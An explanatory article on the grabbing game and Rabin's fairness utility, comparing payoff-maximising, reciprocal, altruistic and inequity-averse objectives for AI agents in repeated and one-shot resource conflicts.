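# Kindness-sensitive utility for AI agents: can reciprocity sustain sharing where payoff-maximisers would grab?

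## What happens in the grabbing game when players care only about payoffs?

In the grabbing game, two players divide something that each would like to have whole. The game comes from economist Matthew Rabin's *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993), which gives a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how much a player values them) for people who return kindness for kindness and spite for spite. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, more often assumes that players care only about their own gains. Designers of AI agents, which now trade, negotiate and draw on shared resources, face the same choice when they decide what counts as a good result for an agent. The grabbing game is a very simple conflict over resources, and selfish play does less damage in it than one might guess.

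Two shoppers find two cans of soup left on the shelf. Each either tries to grab both cans or holds back, and they choose at the same time. If both grab, or if neither does, each gets one can. If only one grabs, that shopper gets both. The stake, X, is the value of one can. The table shows each player's material payoff, which is the value of the cans they get, leaving out any feelings about the other shopper. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

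| | Player 2 grabs | Player 2 shares |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 grabs** | X, X | 2X, 0 |
| **Player 1 shares** | 0, 2X | X, X |

If player 2 grabs, player 1 gets X by grabbing and nothing by sharing. If player 2 shares, player 1 gets 2X by grabbing and X by sharing. Grabbing gives player 1 exactly X more in both cases, so a payoff-maximising agent, one that cares only about its own material payoff, can grab without predicting what the other player will do. This makes grabbing a dominant strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best reply to the other. Since grabbing is always the best reply here, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to grab.

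So far the grabbing game looks like the prisoner's dilemma. In Rabin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 4X each, two who defect get X each, and a lone defector gets 6X while the other player gets nothing. Defecting is dominant, so both players defect in equilibrium. But mutual cooperation Pareto-dominates that equilibrium, meaning that every player prefers it, which makes the game a social dilemma.

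The soup game lacks this feature. Its payoffs add up to 2X in every cell, which makes it a constant-sum game. One player's gain is the other's loss, so no cell can Pareto-dominate another. Mutual sharing and mutual grabbing both give each player one can, so an observer who counts only cans has no reason to prefer sharing. Rabin ranks sharing above grabbing only after adding kindness to the players' utility.

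### Repeating the game

Repetition is the usual way to sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. If the same two players keep meeting, each can respond to what the other did in earlier rounds, so a player tempted to defect has to weigh one good round against many bad ones. The weight of later rounds depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff one round ahead counts δ times as much as the same payoff now, a payoff two rounds ahead δ² times as much, and so on. A low δ can mean that a player is impatient or, if δ is the probability that another round will follow, that the game is likely to end soon. A payoff of X in every round is worth X + δX + δ²X + … = X/(1 − δ).

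The general result about repetition is the folk theorem, which several game theorists found independently in the early 1950s. It uses one more quantity, the minmax payoff: the lowest level to which the others can hold a player who sees the punishment coming and responds as well as possible. The version with discounting is due to Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. Take any combination of average payoffs that the game can generate and that gives every player more than the minmax. If the players are patient enough, some equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game delivers it. (With more than two players the theorem needs an extra technical condition.)

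No payoffs in the soup game meet the theorem's condition that both players average more than their minmax payoff. The worst player 2 can do to player 1 is grab, and player 1 then grabs too and gets X, so the minmax payoff is X. For both players to average more than X, they would need more than 2X in total, and there are only two cans.

For any δ below 1, two payoff-maximisers never share in any equilibrium of the repeated game. Each player can secure at least X per round by always grabbing, so neither averages less than X in equilibrium. Their payoffs always total 2X per round, so both average exactly X from any point that equilibrium play reaches. If player 2 shared at such a point, even with a small probability, player 1 could expect more than X by grabbing in that round and at least X in each later round by continuing to grab. Player 1 would therefore gain by deviating, so play that includes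 any sharing cannot be an equilibrium.

Players have no effective way to punish someone who breaks a pact to share. A player who breaks it gains X today and then faces mutual grabbing forever, which yields the same payoff as the pact. Sharing survives only if players do not discount the future at all and look at their average payoff over an infinite future, and even then they are indifferent between keeping the pact and breaking it. *CoopEval* (2026), by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, proves that repetition, reputation systems, mediators and binding contracts can each sustain an outcome that all players strictly prefer to a one-shot equilibrium. The soup game has no such outcome, so the theorem does not help there.

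### When grabbing wastes something

In practice, grabbing often does damage. Shoppers who lunge may dent the cans, and programs that race for a shared server may slow it for everyone. The wasteful grabbing game accounts for this by changing one cell of the table. When both players grab, each gets X − k, where the damage k is between 0 and X. Grabbing is still dominant, since it earns X − k instead of 0 against a grabber and 2X instead of X against a sharer. But mutual sharing now Pareto-dominates mutual grabbing, which makes the game a social dilemma.

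A threat now has some force. Let both players follow a rule called grim trigger: share until somebody grabs, then grab forever. A player who keeps to the rule gets X in every round, worth X/(1 − δ). A player who breaks it gets 2X once and X − k in every later round, worth 2X + δ(X − k)/(1 − δ). Keeping to the rule is at least as good when

X/(1 − δ) ≥ 2X + δ(X − k)/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives X ≥ 2X(1 − δ) + δ(X − k), which rearranges to

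δ ≥ X/(X + k).

With X = 1 and k = 0.5, the threshold for δ is two thirds. At δ = 0.5, sharing forever is worth 2 and breaking the rule is worth 2.5, so the pact fails. At δ = 0.8, sharing forever is worth 5 and breaking the rule is worth 4, so the pact holds.

If δ is the probability of another round, the average relationship lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds, and the condition says that it must last at least 1 + X/k of them. The less damage grabbing does, the longer the players need to expect to deal with each other:

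| Damage k (with X = 1) | Smallest δ that sustains sharing | Expected rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 101 |
| 0 (the plain game) | none below 1 | no finite number |

For payoff-maximisers, only the ratio of k to X matters, not the size of the stake. Doubling both the value of a can and the damage leaves the threshold unchanged.

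The punishment is credible because mutual grabbing is an equilibrium of the single round, so neither player gains by deviating from it. The lecture slides *Repeated Games* (Manea, 2016) single out this case, in which a one-shot equilibrium already holds every player to the minmax payoff. In other games, punishing may also hurt the punishers, so the rule has to give them a reason to do it.

Grim trigger is harsh, but gentler rules must be chosen carefully. The best known is tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Against it, a payoff-maximiser can alternate between grabbing and sharing, receiving 2X, 0, 2X, 0 and so on. This stream is worth 2X/(1 − δ²), which exceeds X/(1 − δ) for every δ below 1, so tit-for-tat cannot sustain sharing in the wasteful grabbing game, however patient the players are. Taking turns with both cans yields the same total as splitting them, but the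 player who grabs first receives the payoff sooner. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, makes the same comparison for a standard prisoner's dilemma, where tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation but needs a δ of two thirds, compared with one half for grim trigger. A rule that answers a grab with several rounds of mutual grabbing and then returns to sharing does better. With X = 1, k = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, three such rounds reduce the offender's payoff by about 1.22 in present value, more than the 1 gained by grabbing. Two rounds reduce it by only 0.86, which is not enough to deter grabbing.

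### Learning agents as payoff-maximisers

The standard model of AI agents in such games is the payoff-maximiser with a discount factor. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error: the agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) towards whatever brings more reward. With several agents the usual setting is a stochastic game, in which the agents' joint actions both generate rewards and change the state of a common environment. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, write the objective in its ordinary form. Agent i looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of

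Σ δᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ),

where sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ lists the actions of all the agents, and Rᵢ is agent i's own reward. The other agents' actions affect the sum, but their rewards do not appear in it.

The repeated grabbing game is the special case with a single, unchanging state. Leibo and colleagues (2017) introduced richer versions in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. In a sequential social dilemma, cooperating and defecting are patterns of behaviour over time, such as harvesting slowly or stripping a patch bare. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) sorts these environments into public-goods dilemmas, where agents are tempted to let others provide something everyone enjoys, and commons dilemmas, where self-interested agents deplete a shared resource. The wasteful grabbing game is closest to a commons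 dilemma, with k representing the harvest that overuse destroys.

The folk theorem relies on punishment, and an agent whose policy ignores earlier rounds cannot punish anyone. Two such agents therefore have only the one-shot equilibrium, though Garrido-Merchán points out that a single bit of memory is enough to change this. The theorem also depends on δ, which economists treat as a fact about a person, but in a training run the experimenter sets it. In the wasteful game with k = 0.5, a team that sets δ to 0.6 and another that sets it to 0.7 are on opposite sides of the threshold, so a difference in their results may have little to do with their algorithms. Even above the threshold, the theorem shows only that a sharing equilibrium exists. Whether self-interested learners find it is an empirical question.

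The model is also an idealisation. A learner that treats the others as part of its environment has a well-defined problem only while their policies stay fixed, and in joint training all the policies change at once. Language models fit the model more loosely, since they are not trained by playing for points in the game at hand. Researchers usually give them the objective in words. For example, Tewolde and colleagues instruct each language model to maximise its own total points.

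### Where repetition stops helping

Repetition sustains sharing in the wasteful game only under conditions that many AI encounters will not meet. It fails most plainly when two agents meet only once, because they have no future payoffs to lose and grabbing is dominant. Records of past behaviour can partly substitute for a continuing relationship, though less well than theory allows. Tewolde and colleagues ran six language models through four social dilemmas and scaled the average payoff so that 0 meant universal defection and 1 universal cooperation. The models scored 0.07 in single games and 0.59 when they repeatedly faced the same partners. They scored 0.32 when partners changed every round but their records were visible, and 0.23 when the records also covered the partners' own past partners.

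Some meetings that look one-off are part of a repeated game between the players' advisers. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) models a few language models that each advise many clients, who meet at random. Two given clients may never meet twice, but the models advising them interact in every period. The models can detect from overall frequencies of play whether one of them has begun to advise differently, and they can respond by punishing for several periods. The paper uses this to prove a folk theorem for the advisers. The result is only partly reassuring, because folk theorems support bad outcomes as well as good ones.

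A known last round also undoes cooperation. In that round, the players have no future cooperation to lose, so both grab regardless of what happened earlier. The second-to-last round then cannot influence the last, so both grab there as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Experimenters therefore often end games at random. Tewolde and colleagues continued theirs with probability 0.8 after each round.

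Hidden actions weaken the threat more gradually. A shopper who holds back and leaves empty-handed knows what happened, but an agent drawing on a large pool may see only that the level has dropped. Suppose players detect a grab with probability q and never raise a false alarm. The expected punishment then falls from k to qk per round, and the threshold under grim trigger rises to X/(X + qk). With X = 1 and k = 0.5, a one-in-two chance of detection raises it from 0.67 to 0.8. False alarms make matters worse, since players then sometimes punish an innocent partner and lower their own payoffs too. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) shows that sufficiently patient players can overcome this problem by running a statistical test on the observed record and punishing only when the evidence meets a set standard. This extends the theorem, but the added accuracy requires more patience, and impatience is the one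 problem repetition cannot fix, because players below the threshold value the future too little.

### Fairness without special preferences

Where the conditions do hold, the problem is that there are many equilibria, and self-interest does not determine which one the players will settle on. Always grabbing remains an equilibrium of the repeated wasteful game for any δ. With X = 1 and k = 0.5, sufficiently patient players can also sustain any division of the two cans that leaves each with an average above 0.5, so one player may end up with almost three times as much as the other.

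The economist Ken Binmore argues in *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007) that fairness norms evolved to help groups coordinate on one equilibrium among many, much as the French settled on driving on the right and the Japanese on the left. These norms need no outside enforcement because self-interested players would keep to the resulting arrangements anyway, provided they are patient, expect to go on meeting and can easily monitor each other. His example from nature is the vampire bat, which may starve after a few nights without blood. Bats feed hungry roostmates, related or not, and favour those that have fed them before. On this view, reciprocity is a strategy that a player can follow without valuing kindness.

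Binmore's *Why do people cooperate?* (2006) uses this to argue against economists who explain generosity by writing concern for others into the utility function. Somewhat more than half of laboratory subjects cooperate the first time they play a prisoner's dilemma. Binmore attributes this to habit, because the game resembles the repeated dealings of ordinary life and people apply the norm that works there. When the Orma, an East African people, gave generously in a public-goods experiment, the researcher's local assistants at once recognised the experiment as the "harambee" game, after the village collections to which everyone must contribute. Binmore reports that the habit fades with experience, and that about 90 per cent of subjects end up contributing nothing when they play public-goods games repeatedly with new partners. He grants that most people will make small sacrifices for strangers,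 and traces this to a past in which most members of a group were kin.

Critics accept more of this than the tone of the debate suggests. Robert Sugden, commenting on the 2007 lecture, agreed that norms are conventions that grow out of repeated dealings, and doubted only that fairness norms have the special structure Binmore sees in them. Sugden observed that drivers at a crossroads let the first arrival go first, and come to see a breach as unfair because everyone expects the rule to hold. Herbert Gintis disagrees more deeply. In *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice*, he objects that folk-theorem equilibria lack dynamic stability in games with several players, and presents evidence that people have a real taste for rewarding cooperators and punishing defectors. For AI, the stability objection matters more than the dispute over human motives. Binmore's complaint that fitted utility functions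 predict people badly does not apply to a designer, who writes the agent's objective and need not infer it. His claim that the extra term is unnecessary does apply, but it depends on the equilibria being stable.

The claim is strong for the wasteful grabbing game, where patient agents that can observe each other need only a shared convention, such as one can each, and a long enough punishment to sustain sharing. In the plain game, no equilibrium among payoff-maximisers includes any sharing, so a convention has no sharing equilibrium to select. A shopper who leaves the second can on the shelf in the plain game is either acting on a habit from some other game or cares about something other than how much soup they get.

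## How does kindness enter the utility function, and what does it change?

Rabin models two shoppers who each care about soup and about how the other treats them. He assumes that people will give up some of their own material payoff to help someone who is being kind or to hurt someone who is being unkind, and that both motives affect behaviour more when the sacrifice is smaller.

Rabin's evidence is better for the first two premises than for the third. In one-shot experiments, people typically paid 40 to 60 per cent of what would have been best for the group into a common fund, although each would have done best by paying close to nothing. They were much less willing to pay when they thought others were not doing their share, so Rabin rejects the idea that people simply like to help. For the third premise he relies mainly on intuition. He expects most people to refuse ten cents from someone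 who keeps the other 90 cents of a dollar, and very few to refuse $1 million from someone who keeps $9 million.

### Putting a number on kindness

How kind a choice is depends on what the chooser could have done instead. Suppose player 1 has some belief about what player 2 will do. Each of player 1's options then leads to a pair of payoffs, one for each player. Call the most that player 2 could get from these options "high" and the least "worst". A third number, "low", is the least that player 2 could get if player 1 avoids waste, that is, if player 1 picks a Pareto-efficient option, one that no other option beats for one player without hurting the other. The equitable payoff is the midpoint between high and low:

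equitable payoff = (high + low)/2.

The kindness function compares this with what player 2 actually gets:

f₁ = (player 2's payoff − equitable payoff)/(high − worst).

Rabin sets kindness to zero if nothing player 1 can do affects player 2's payoff. A lecture by the economist Mark Dean, *Social Preferences* (2017), gives an example with four options. The high payoff is 9, the low payoff is 1 and the worst payoff is −1, so the equitable payoff is 5 and the range is 10.

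| Player 1's option | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 | +0.4 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 7 | 1 | −0.4 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −0.6 |

Option D hurts both players, so it does not count towards the midpoint. Otherwise player 1 would get credit just for not choosing it. D does count towards the range, which keeps kindness between −1 and +1/2.

The utility function adds kindness to the material payoff π:

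U₁ = π₁ + θ × f̃₂ × (1 + f₁).

The term f̃₂ is how kind player 1 believes player 2 is being. If it is positive, player 1 gains by being kinder in return, and if it is negative, player 1 gains by being less kind. The reciprocity weight θ is an addition to Rabin's formula, which in effect sets it to 1. Rabin notes that he has not fixed the units of the material payoffs or how strong fairness is relative to self-interest, so his numerical results are only qualitative. Adding θ makes the exchange rate between kindness and payoff explicit, because θ has the same units as the payoffs. The model includes the third premise by keeping kindness within fixed bounds however large the payoffs become.

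The "1 +" has no effect on behaviour, because it adds θ × f̃₂ to player 1's utility and player 1's own choice does not change that amount. Rabin includes it for realism, so that being treated badly lowers a player's utility and revenge can reduce that loss but never turn it into a gain.

### Why beliefs have to enter utility

In ordinary game theory, utility depends on what the players do, but kindness-sensitive utility also depends on what they believe, because the same act can be kind or unkind depending on what the actor expected to follow. *Modelling Kindness* (Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, 2018) illustrates this with a game in which player 1 either stops, which gives player 2 a payoff of 1, or hands the next move to player 2. Handing over the move is kind if player 1 expects player 2 to make a move that earns player 2 a payoff of 3, but unkind if player 1 expects a move that leaves player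 2 worse off than stopping would. To judge player 1's kindness, player 2 therefore needs a second-order belief, which is a belief about what player 1 believes player 2 will do.

*Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality* (Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1989) developed the mathematics for this. In a psychological game, payoffs depend on beliefs as well as actions. In equilibrium, every player does the best they can given their beliefs, and all the beliefs are correct. *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) later extended the framework. Rabin derived the psychological game from an ordinary table of material payoffs, so his model applies to any two-player game with finitely many options. He calls an equilibrium of this derived game a fairness equilibrium.

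He also shows that, in general, no adjusted payoff table could replace the beliefs. In battle of the sexes, a coordination game, player 1 can strictly prefer one reply to player 2's move in one equilibrium and a different reply to the same move in another. This would be impossible if utility depended only on actions.

In an equilibrium check, an agent considering a switch from sharing to grabbing keeps its estimate of the other player's kindness fixed, because the other player still expects it to share. Baumann and Baumann (2025) stress this point in *Some Thoughts on Rabin Fairness*, a mathematical re-examination of the model, and ask what would happen if the second-order belief changed along with the action. It would make no difference in the grabbing game, as the calculation shows.

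### The grabbing game with reciprocal agents

Suppose player 2 shares. Player 2 gets one can, worth X, if player 1 also shares, and nothing if player 1 grabs. Neither option is wasteful, so the equitable payoff is X/2 and the range is X. The kindness of sharing is (X − X/2)/X = +1/2, and the kindness of grabbing is (0 − X/2)/X = −1/2.

Now suppose player 2 grabs. Player 1 can give player 2 both cans by sharing or one can by grabbing. The equitable payoff rises to 3X/2, but the range is still X, so sharing again has a kindness of +1/2 and grabbing −1/2. Kindness in this game depends only on the act itself. Second-order beliefs drop out, and an ordinary table can show the utility of a reciprocal agent:

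| | Other player grabs | Other player shares |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent grabs** | X − θ/4 | 2X + θ/4 |
| **Agent shares** | −3θ/4 | X + 3θ/4 |

If the other player shares, the agent gets X + θ × 1/2 × 3/2 = X + 3θ/4 by sharing and 2X + θ × 1/2 × 1/2 = 2X + θ/4 by grabbing. Sharing is at least as good when

X + 3θ/4 ≥ 2X + θ/4, that is, when X ≤ θ/2.

Sharing is therefore possible in equilibrium between two reciprocal agents only if the value of a can, X, is no more than half the reciprocity weight, θ. With θ = 1 and X = 0.2, sharing yields a utility of 0.95 and grabbing yields 0.65. If X rises to 0.8, sharing yields 1.55 and grabbing yields 1.85, so an agent would rather grab the second can.

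If the other player grabs, the agent gets X − θ/4 by grabbing and −3θ/4 by sharing. Grabbing is better by X + θ/2, so mutual grabbing is an equilibrium at any stake and any reciprocity weight. It is never an equilibrium for one agent to share while the other grabs, since the sharer would rather grab. Baumann and Baumann wrote a program that finds the fairness equilibria in which players do not randomise. For θ = 1, it likewise finds mutual sharing for X up to 1/2 and mutual grabbing for every X.

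Each player gets one can in either equilibrium, but each player's utility is higher when both share, by (X + 3θ/4) − (X − θ/4) = θ. Sharing therefore Pareto-dominates grabbing, which it would not do if utility depended only on cans. The difference stays at θ even as X approaches zero. Rabin finds this realistic, because two people who fight over a couple of cans probably mind the bad temper more than the loss of the soup.

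This difference comes entirely from the "1 +". Without it, mutual sharing and mutual grabbing would both be worth X + θ/4, because two negative kindness values multiply to a positive number. Agents would behave exactly as before but would have no reason to prefer one equilibrium to the other. Dean's lecture slides use this shorter formula. Reciprocal agents can therefore settle on sharing whether or not it leaves them better off, and whether it does depends on an assumption about how unkindness feels. When the agents are machines, it is up to their designer to decide whether such a gain matters.

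In the wasteful grabbing game, where each player loses k if both grab, the kindness values stay the same as long as k is below X. The condition for sharing also stays the same, because it compares the utility of sharing with a sharer to that of grabbing from one, and k affects neither. Mutual grabbing remains an equilibrium, and the utility gap grows to θ + k. Reciprocity can therefore sustain sharing in a single meeting, even without damage, if the stake is low enough. In repeated play, whatever the stake, the threat of future grabbing can sustain sharing only if the players are patient and mutual grabbing does some damage.

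The same reasoning can be checked against Rabin's prisoner's dilemma. Whenever each player has two options and neither is wasteful, kindness is +1/2 or −1/2, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if the material gain from defecting is at most θ/2. In Rabin's version a defector gets 6X instead of 4X, a gain of 2X, so cooperation requires X ≤ θ/4. With θ = 1 the threshold is 1/4, the same as in his paper, although he requires X to be less than 1/4, while Baumann and Baumann include 1/4 itself because an indifferent player has no reason to switch.

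### Small stakes, large stakes and the hostile equilibrium

Rabin proves that these results follow a general pattern. In a mutual-max outcome, such as mutual sharing, each player gives the other as much as possible, given the other's choice. In a mutual-min outcome, such as mutual grabbing, each gives the other as little as possible.

A Nash equilibrium that is also mutual-max or mutual-min is always a fairness equilibrium, because the players can follow self-interest and their feelings at once. Mutual grabbing therefore remains an equilibrium at any stake. When stakes are very small, players act almost entirely on their feelings, and the fairness equilibria are roughly the mutual-max and mutual-min outcomes, whether or not those are Nash equilibria. As stakes become very large, self-interest outweighs feelings and the fairness equilibria are roughly the Nash equilibria. Including feelings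 in the utility function can remove equilibria as well as add them. In chicken, a game in which each side hopes the other will back down, neither of the usual equilibria remains at small stakes, because the player who backs down would rather retaliate.

In any fairness equilibrium, either both players are kind or neither is. A kind player gives up some material payoff to benefit the other, and a reciprocal agent has no reason to do that for someone who is not kind in return.

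For a designer, the most important of these results is Proposition 6, which shows that every game has a fairness equilibrium in which neither player is kind. To prove it, Rabin considers agents who respond to unkindness but not to kindness. The existence theorem of Geanakoplos and colleagues guarantees that such agents have an equilibrium. Nobody is kind in it, since kindness would lower an agent's own payoff without bringing any benefit in return. Agents who reciprocate both kindness and unkindness would have the same incentives there, so it is an equilibrium for them too. But not every game has a fairness equilibrium in which the players are kind. In the prisoner's dilemma with large stakes, the only fairness equilibrium is mutual defection, and both players feel hostile afterwards.

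The theorem assumes that kindness varies smoothly with beliefs. Rabin's standard function can jump, so the result covers only smoothed versions of it. The proposition also allows players to randomise. Baumann and Baumann show that this matters in matching pennies, where each player shows heads or tails and one wins if the coins match. In the only fairness equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal odds, and kindness is zero. Baumann and Baumann don't know of any game that has no equilibrium under the standard function, or of any proof that every game has one.

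Raising θ makes sharing possible at higher stakes but never rules out mutual grabbing as an equilibrium. Adding some unconditional altruism can rule it out. Rabin suggests replacing f̃₂ in the utility function with a + (1 − a)f̃₂, where a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on pure altruism. In the grabbing game, an agent that meets a grabber then gains θ(3a − 1)/2 in fairness utility by sharing and loses soup worth X. If a is above one third and X is low enough, sharing is better even against a grabber, so mutual grabbing is no longer an equilibrium. With a = 2/3, this happens for any X below θ/2. The drawback is that anyone who grabs from such an agent gets both cans.

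### Altruism and inequity aversion

Two simpler utility functions would also make an agent care about the other player, without any reference to beliefs. A simple altruist adds the other player's payoff to its own with a weight w:

U₁ = π₁ + wπ₂.

If the other player shares, the altruist gets X + wX by sharing and 2X by grabbing, so it shares only if w is at least 1. If the other player grabs, the altruist gets 2wX by sharing and X + wX by grabbing, so the same condition applies. Whatever the size of X, the altruist must care about a stranger's soup at least as much as its own before it leaves the second can, and if it cares more, it shares with grabbers as well as sharers.

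Rabin uses the prisoner's dilemma to make a related argument against pure altruism as an explanation of human behaviour. A pure altruist who gives up 2X to help a cooperator by 4X should also be willing to give up X to help a defector by 5X. Yet people who cooperate with cooperators often defect when they expect the other player to defect.

In the wasteful grabbing game, altruism can produce the opposite of reciprocity, with the altruist yielding to grabbers and grabbing from sharers. Suppose X = 1, k = 0.5 and w = 0.5. Against a grabber, the altruist's utility is 1 from sharing and 0.75 from grabbing, because fighting is wasteful. Against a sharer, it is 1.5 from sharing and 2 from grabbing.

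The other simple option is to make the agent dislike unequal outcomes. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, showed that if some people care about equity, this can explain why people drive hard bargains in competitive markets but share in other settings. Their utility function, as Dean presents it for two players, is

U₁ = π₁ − α × max(π₂ − π₁, 0) − β × max(π₁ − π₂, 0).

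The envy weight α measures how much the agent dislikes having less than the other player, and the guilt weight β how much it dislikes having more. Against a sharer, the agent gets X by sharing and 2X − 2βX by grabbing, since grabbing puts it 2X ahead. It therefore shares if β is at least 1/2, whatever the stake. Against a grabber, it gets X by grabbing and −2αX by sharing, so it grabs. Inequity aversion thus supports the same two equilibria as reciprocity, mutual sharing and mutual grabbing, but without the limit on the stake. Each player's utility is X in both equilibria because the cans are split evenly.

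| Agent | Mutual sharing is an equilibrium if | Mutual grabbing is an equilibrium if | Utility gap in favour of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff-maximiser | never | always | 0 |
| Simple altruist | w ≥ 1 | w ≤ 1 | 0 |
| Inequity-averse agent | β ≥ 1/2 | always | 0 |
| Reciprocal agent | X ≤ θ/2 | always | θ |

If sharing is all the designer wants, inequity aversion looks like the better choice here, because it is easier to compute and works at any stake. But it ignores intention. Rabin describes a prisoner's dilemma in which player 2 has no choice but to cooperate. Player 1 then always defects, because player 1 isn't grateful for forced cooperation. Similarly, in the grabbing game, a partner that cannot grab has zero kindness, so a reciprocal agent takes both cans at any stake, while an inequity-averse agent with β of at least 1/2 still shares. This result is awkward for AI agents, since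 one way to make an agent safe to deal with is to remove its ability to grab.

### Disputes over the kindness function

Baumann and Baumann ask why the kindness of a choice should depend on the worst option as well as on the worst efficient one. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger explain why wasteful options need special treatment. If player 1 could also choose "murder/suicide", which costs each player 100, including it in the midpoint would make all of player 1's other options look kind. Leaving wasteful options out of the midpoint solves that problem, but they still widen the range in the denominator, which Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger set aside in their discussion.

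Adding an option that nobody would want to use can greatly lower the highest stake at which agents can share. Suppose either shopper can also knock over the shelf, in which case both lose X whatever the other does. When the other player shares, this option doubles the range of payoffs from X to 2X, so the kindness of sharing falls from 1/2 to 1/4 and that of grabbing rises from −1/2 to −1/4. The highest stake at which agents can share then falls from θ/2 to θ/8. Software agents with access to a shared system usually have some destructive option of this kind, so their designer would have to decide which options count when measuring kindness.

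Rabin anticipated part of this criticism. His appendix shows that his propositions hold for a broad class of kindness functions. Kindness must be bounded and must rise with what the other player gets, the equitable payoff must lie strictly between the ends of the efficient range, and rescaling all payoffs together must leave kindness unchanged. So a specific threshold such as θ/2 depends on which kindness function is used, but the general pattern of small and large stakes holds across the class.

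The requirement about rescaling is questionable because it implies that someone whose offer to split $1 million evenly is refused feels no more insulted than someone who offered to split $1. Rabin concedes that this is unrealistic and lets the fairness term grow with the stake, as long as it grows more slowly than the material payoffs. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger instead measure kindness in units of payoff, without dividing by the range, and multiply the two players' kindness values by a sensitivity Y. In the grabbing game, kindness is then X/2 or −X/2. Sharing with a sharer yields X + YX²/4 and grabbing yields 2X − YX²/4, so mutual sharing is an equilibrium only if X is at least 2/Y. The stake therefore has to be large enough, whereas with Rabin's rescaled kindness it had to be small enough. Their formula also lacks the "1 +", so both equilibria give the same utility. Anyone building a reciprocal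 agent therefore has to choose how kindness scales before working out at what stakes the agent will share.

A different complaint is that help does not count as kind unless the helper gives something up. Rabin illustrates his third premise with farmers near Ithaca, New York, who leave vegetables on a roadside table with a cash box fixed to it and trust passers-by to pay. When Baumann and Baumann modelled this as a game, they found that paying is part of a fairness equilibrium only if the stall costs the farmer a little more than selling at the market. If it costs the same, the farmer gives up nothing by setting it up, so it is not kind and the buyer feels no need to reciprocate. Once there is a sacrifice, though, its size does not matter, because the function measures only the effect on the recipient, as Isoni and Sugden (2018) point out in *Reciprocity and the Paradox of Trust in psychological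 game theory*.

Isoni and Sugden show that the same feature rules out mutually beneficial trust. In their game, player 1 can hold, which leaves both players with 0, or send. If player 1 sends, player 2 can keep, which gives player 1 −1 and player 2 3, or return, which gives each player 1. If player 1 fully expects player 2 to return, the choice is between 0 for both and 1 for both, so sending is sensible but its kindness is zero. Player 2 therefore has no kindness to reciprocate and keeps. Player 1 foresees this and holds. Rabin noticed the problem in a similar game about leaving a business partnership, and suggested that a wish to reward trust might be a separate emotion. In *A theory of reciprocity*, Falk and Fischbacher (2006) let both outcomes and intentions determine kindness, but Isoni and Sugden find that this model does not support trust in their game either.

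Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger reply that the problem comes from letting beliefs decide which options are wasteful. They consider a firm that can pay a high wage in the hope that the worker will put in more effort. Under Rabin's definition, the high wage is kind while the firm thinks extra effort is unlikely. Once the firm puts the probability above one half, the low wage counts as wasteful given that belief, and the kindness of the high wage drops abruptly from 0.75 to zero (in units of payoff). They find this jump implausible and argue that a firm that pays well can be kind even if it expects to gain. In their model, an option is wasteful only if another option is at least as good for everyone, and sometimes better, whatever the other player does. Holding is then not wasteful, because player 2 might keep, so sending is kind and a sufficiently reciprocal player 2 returns. Pierpaolo Battigalli's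 lecture slides, *Reciprocity* (2025), reach a similar result for another trust game, in which trusting is always kind, but least kind when the first player is certain that the second will share.

Isoni and Sugden found a flaw in this solution. They changed the payoffs so that player 2 always gains more by returning than by keeping, and player 1 gains by sending whatever player 2 does. Sending should not count as kind here. Under Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's original definition, it was kind if player 2 would lose half a unit by keeping but not if player 2 would gain half a unit, although player 2 had no reason to keep in either case. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger accepted the point and revised the definition so that an option also counts as wasteful if it is never better for the chooser and sometimes worse. Sending then has zero kindness in both versions, and trust still works in the original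 game.

Isoni and Sugden think that Rabin described a real motive correctly, but that people who trust each other act on a different one. They call it reciprocal cooperation, which means doing one's part in an arrangement that benefits both sides, provided the other does theirs. Expecting to gain from an act makes it less of a gift but no less cooperative. Under Rabin's function, however, if an agent goes first in a deal and expects to be repaid, its partner has no reason to be grateful. The one-shot grabbing game avoids this problem because a sharer gives up a can whatever the other player does.

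## Which of the two equilibria would learning agents reach?

A payoff-maximiser in the grabbing game always grabs, because grabbing gives it a higher payoff whatever the other shopper does. When the stake X is below θ/2, a reciprocal agent prefers to share with a sharer and grab from a grabber, so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Two such agents therefore face a coordination problem with two equilibria. Learning agents form their expectations from experience, so which equilibrium they reach depends on where they start and how they learn.

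### How many others have to share

Rabin shows when each outcome is an equilibrium, but he does not calculate how confident an agent must be before it shares. The answer follows from his definitions. Suppose an agent meets partners at random from a population in which a fraction p share. Sharing costs the agent one can, worth X, whoever the partner is. It also raises the agent's kindness from −1/2 to +1/2, which adds θ/2 to its utility if the partner shares and subtracts θ/2 if the partner grabs. On average, sharing therefore adds θ(p − 1/2) in fairness utility, and the agent shares when

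θ(p − 1/2) ≥ X, that is, when p ≥ p* = 1/2 + X/θ.

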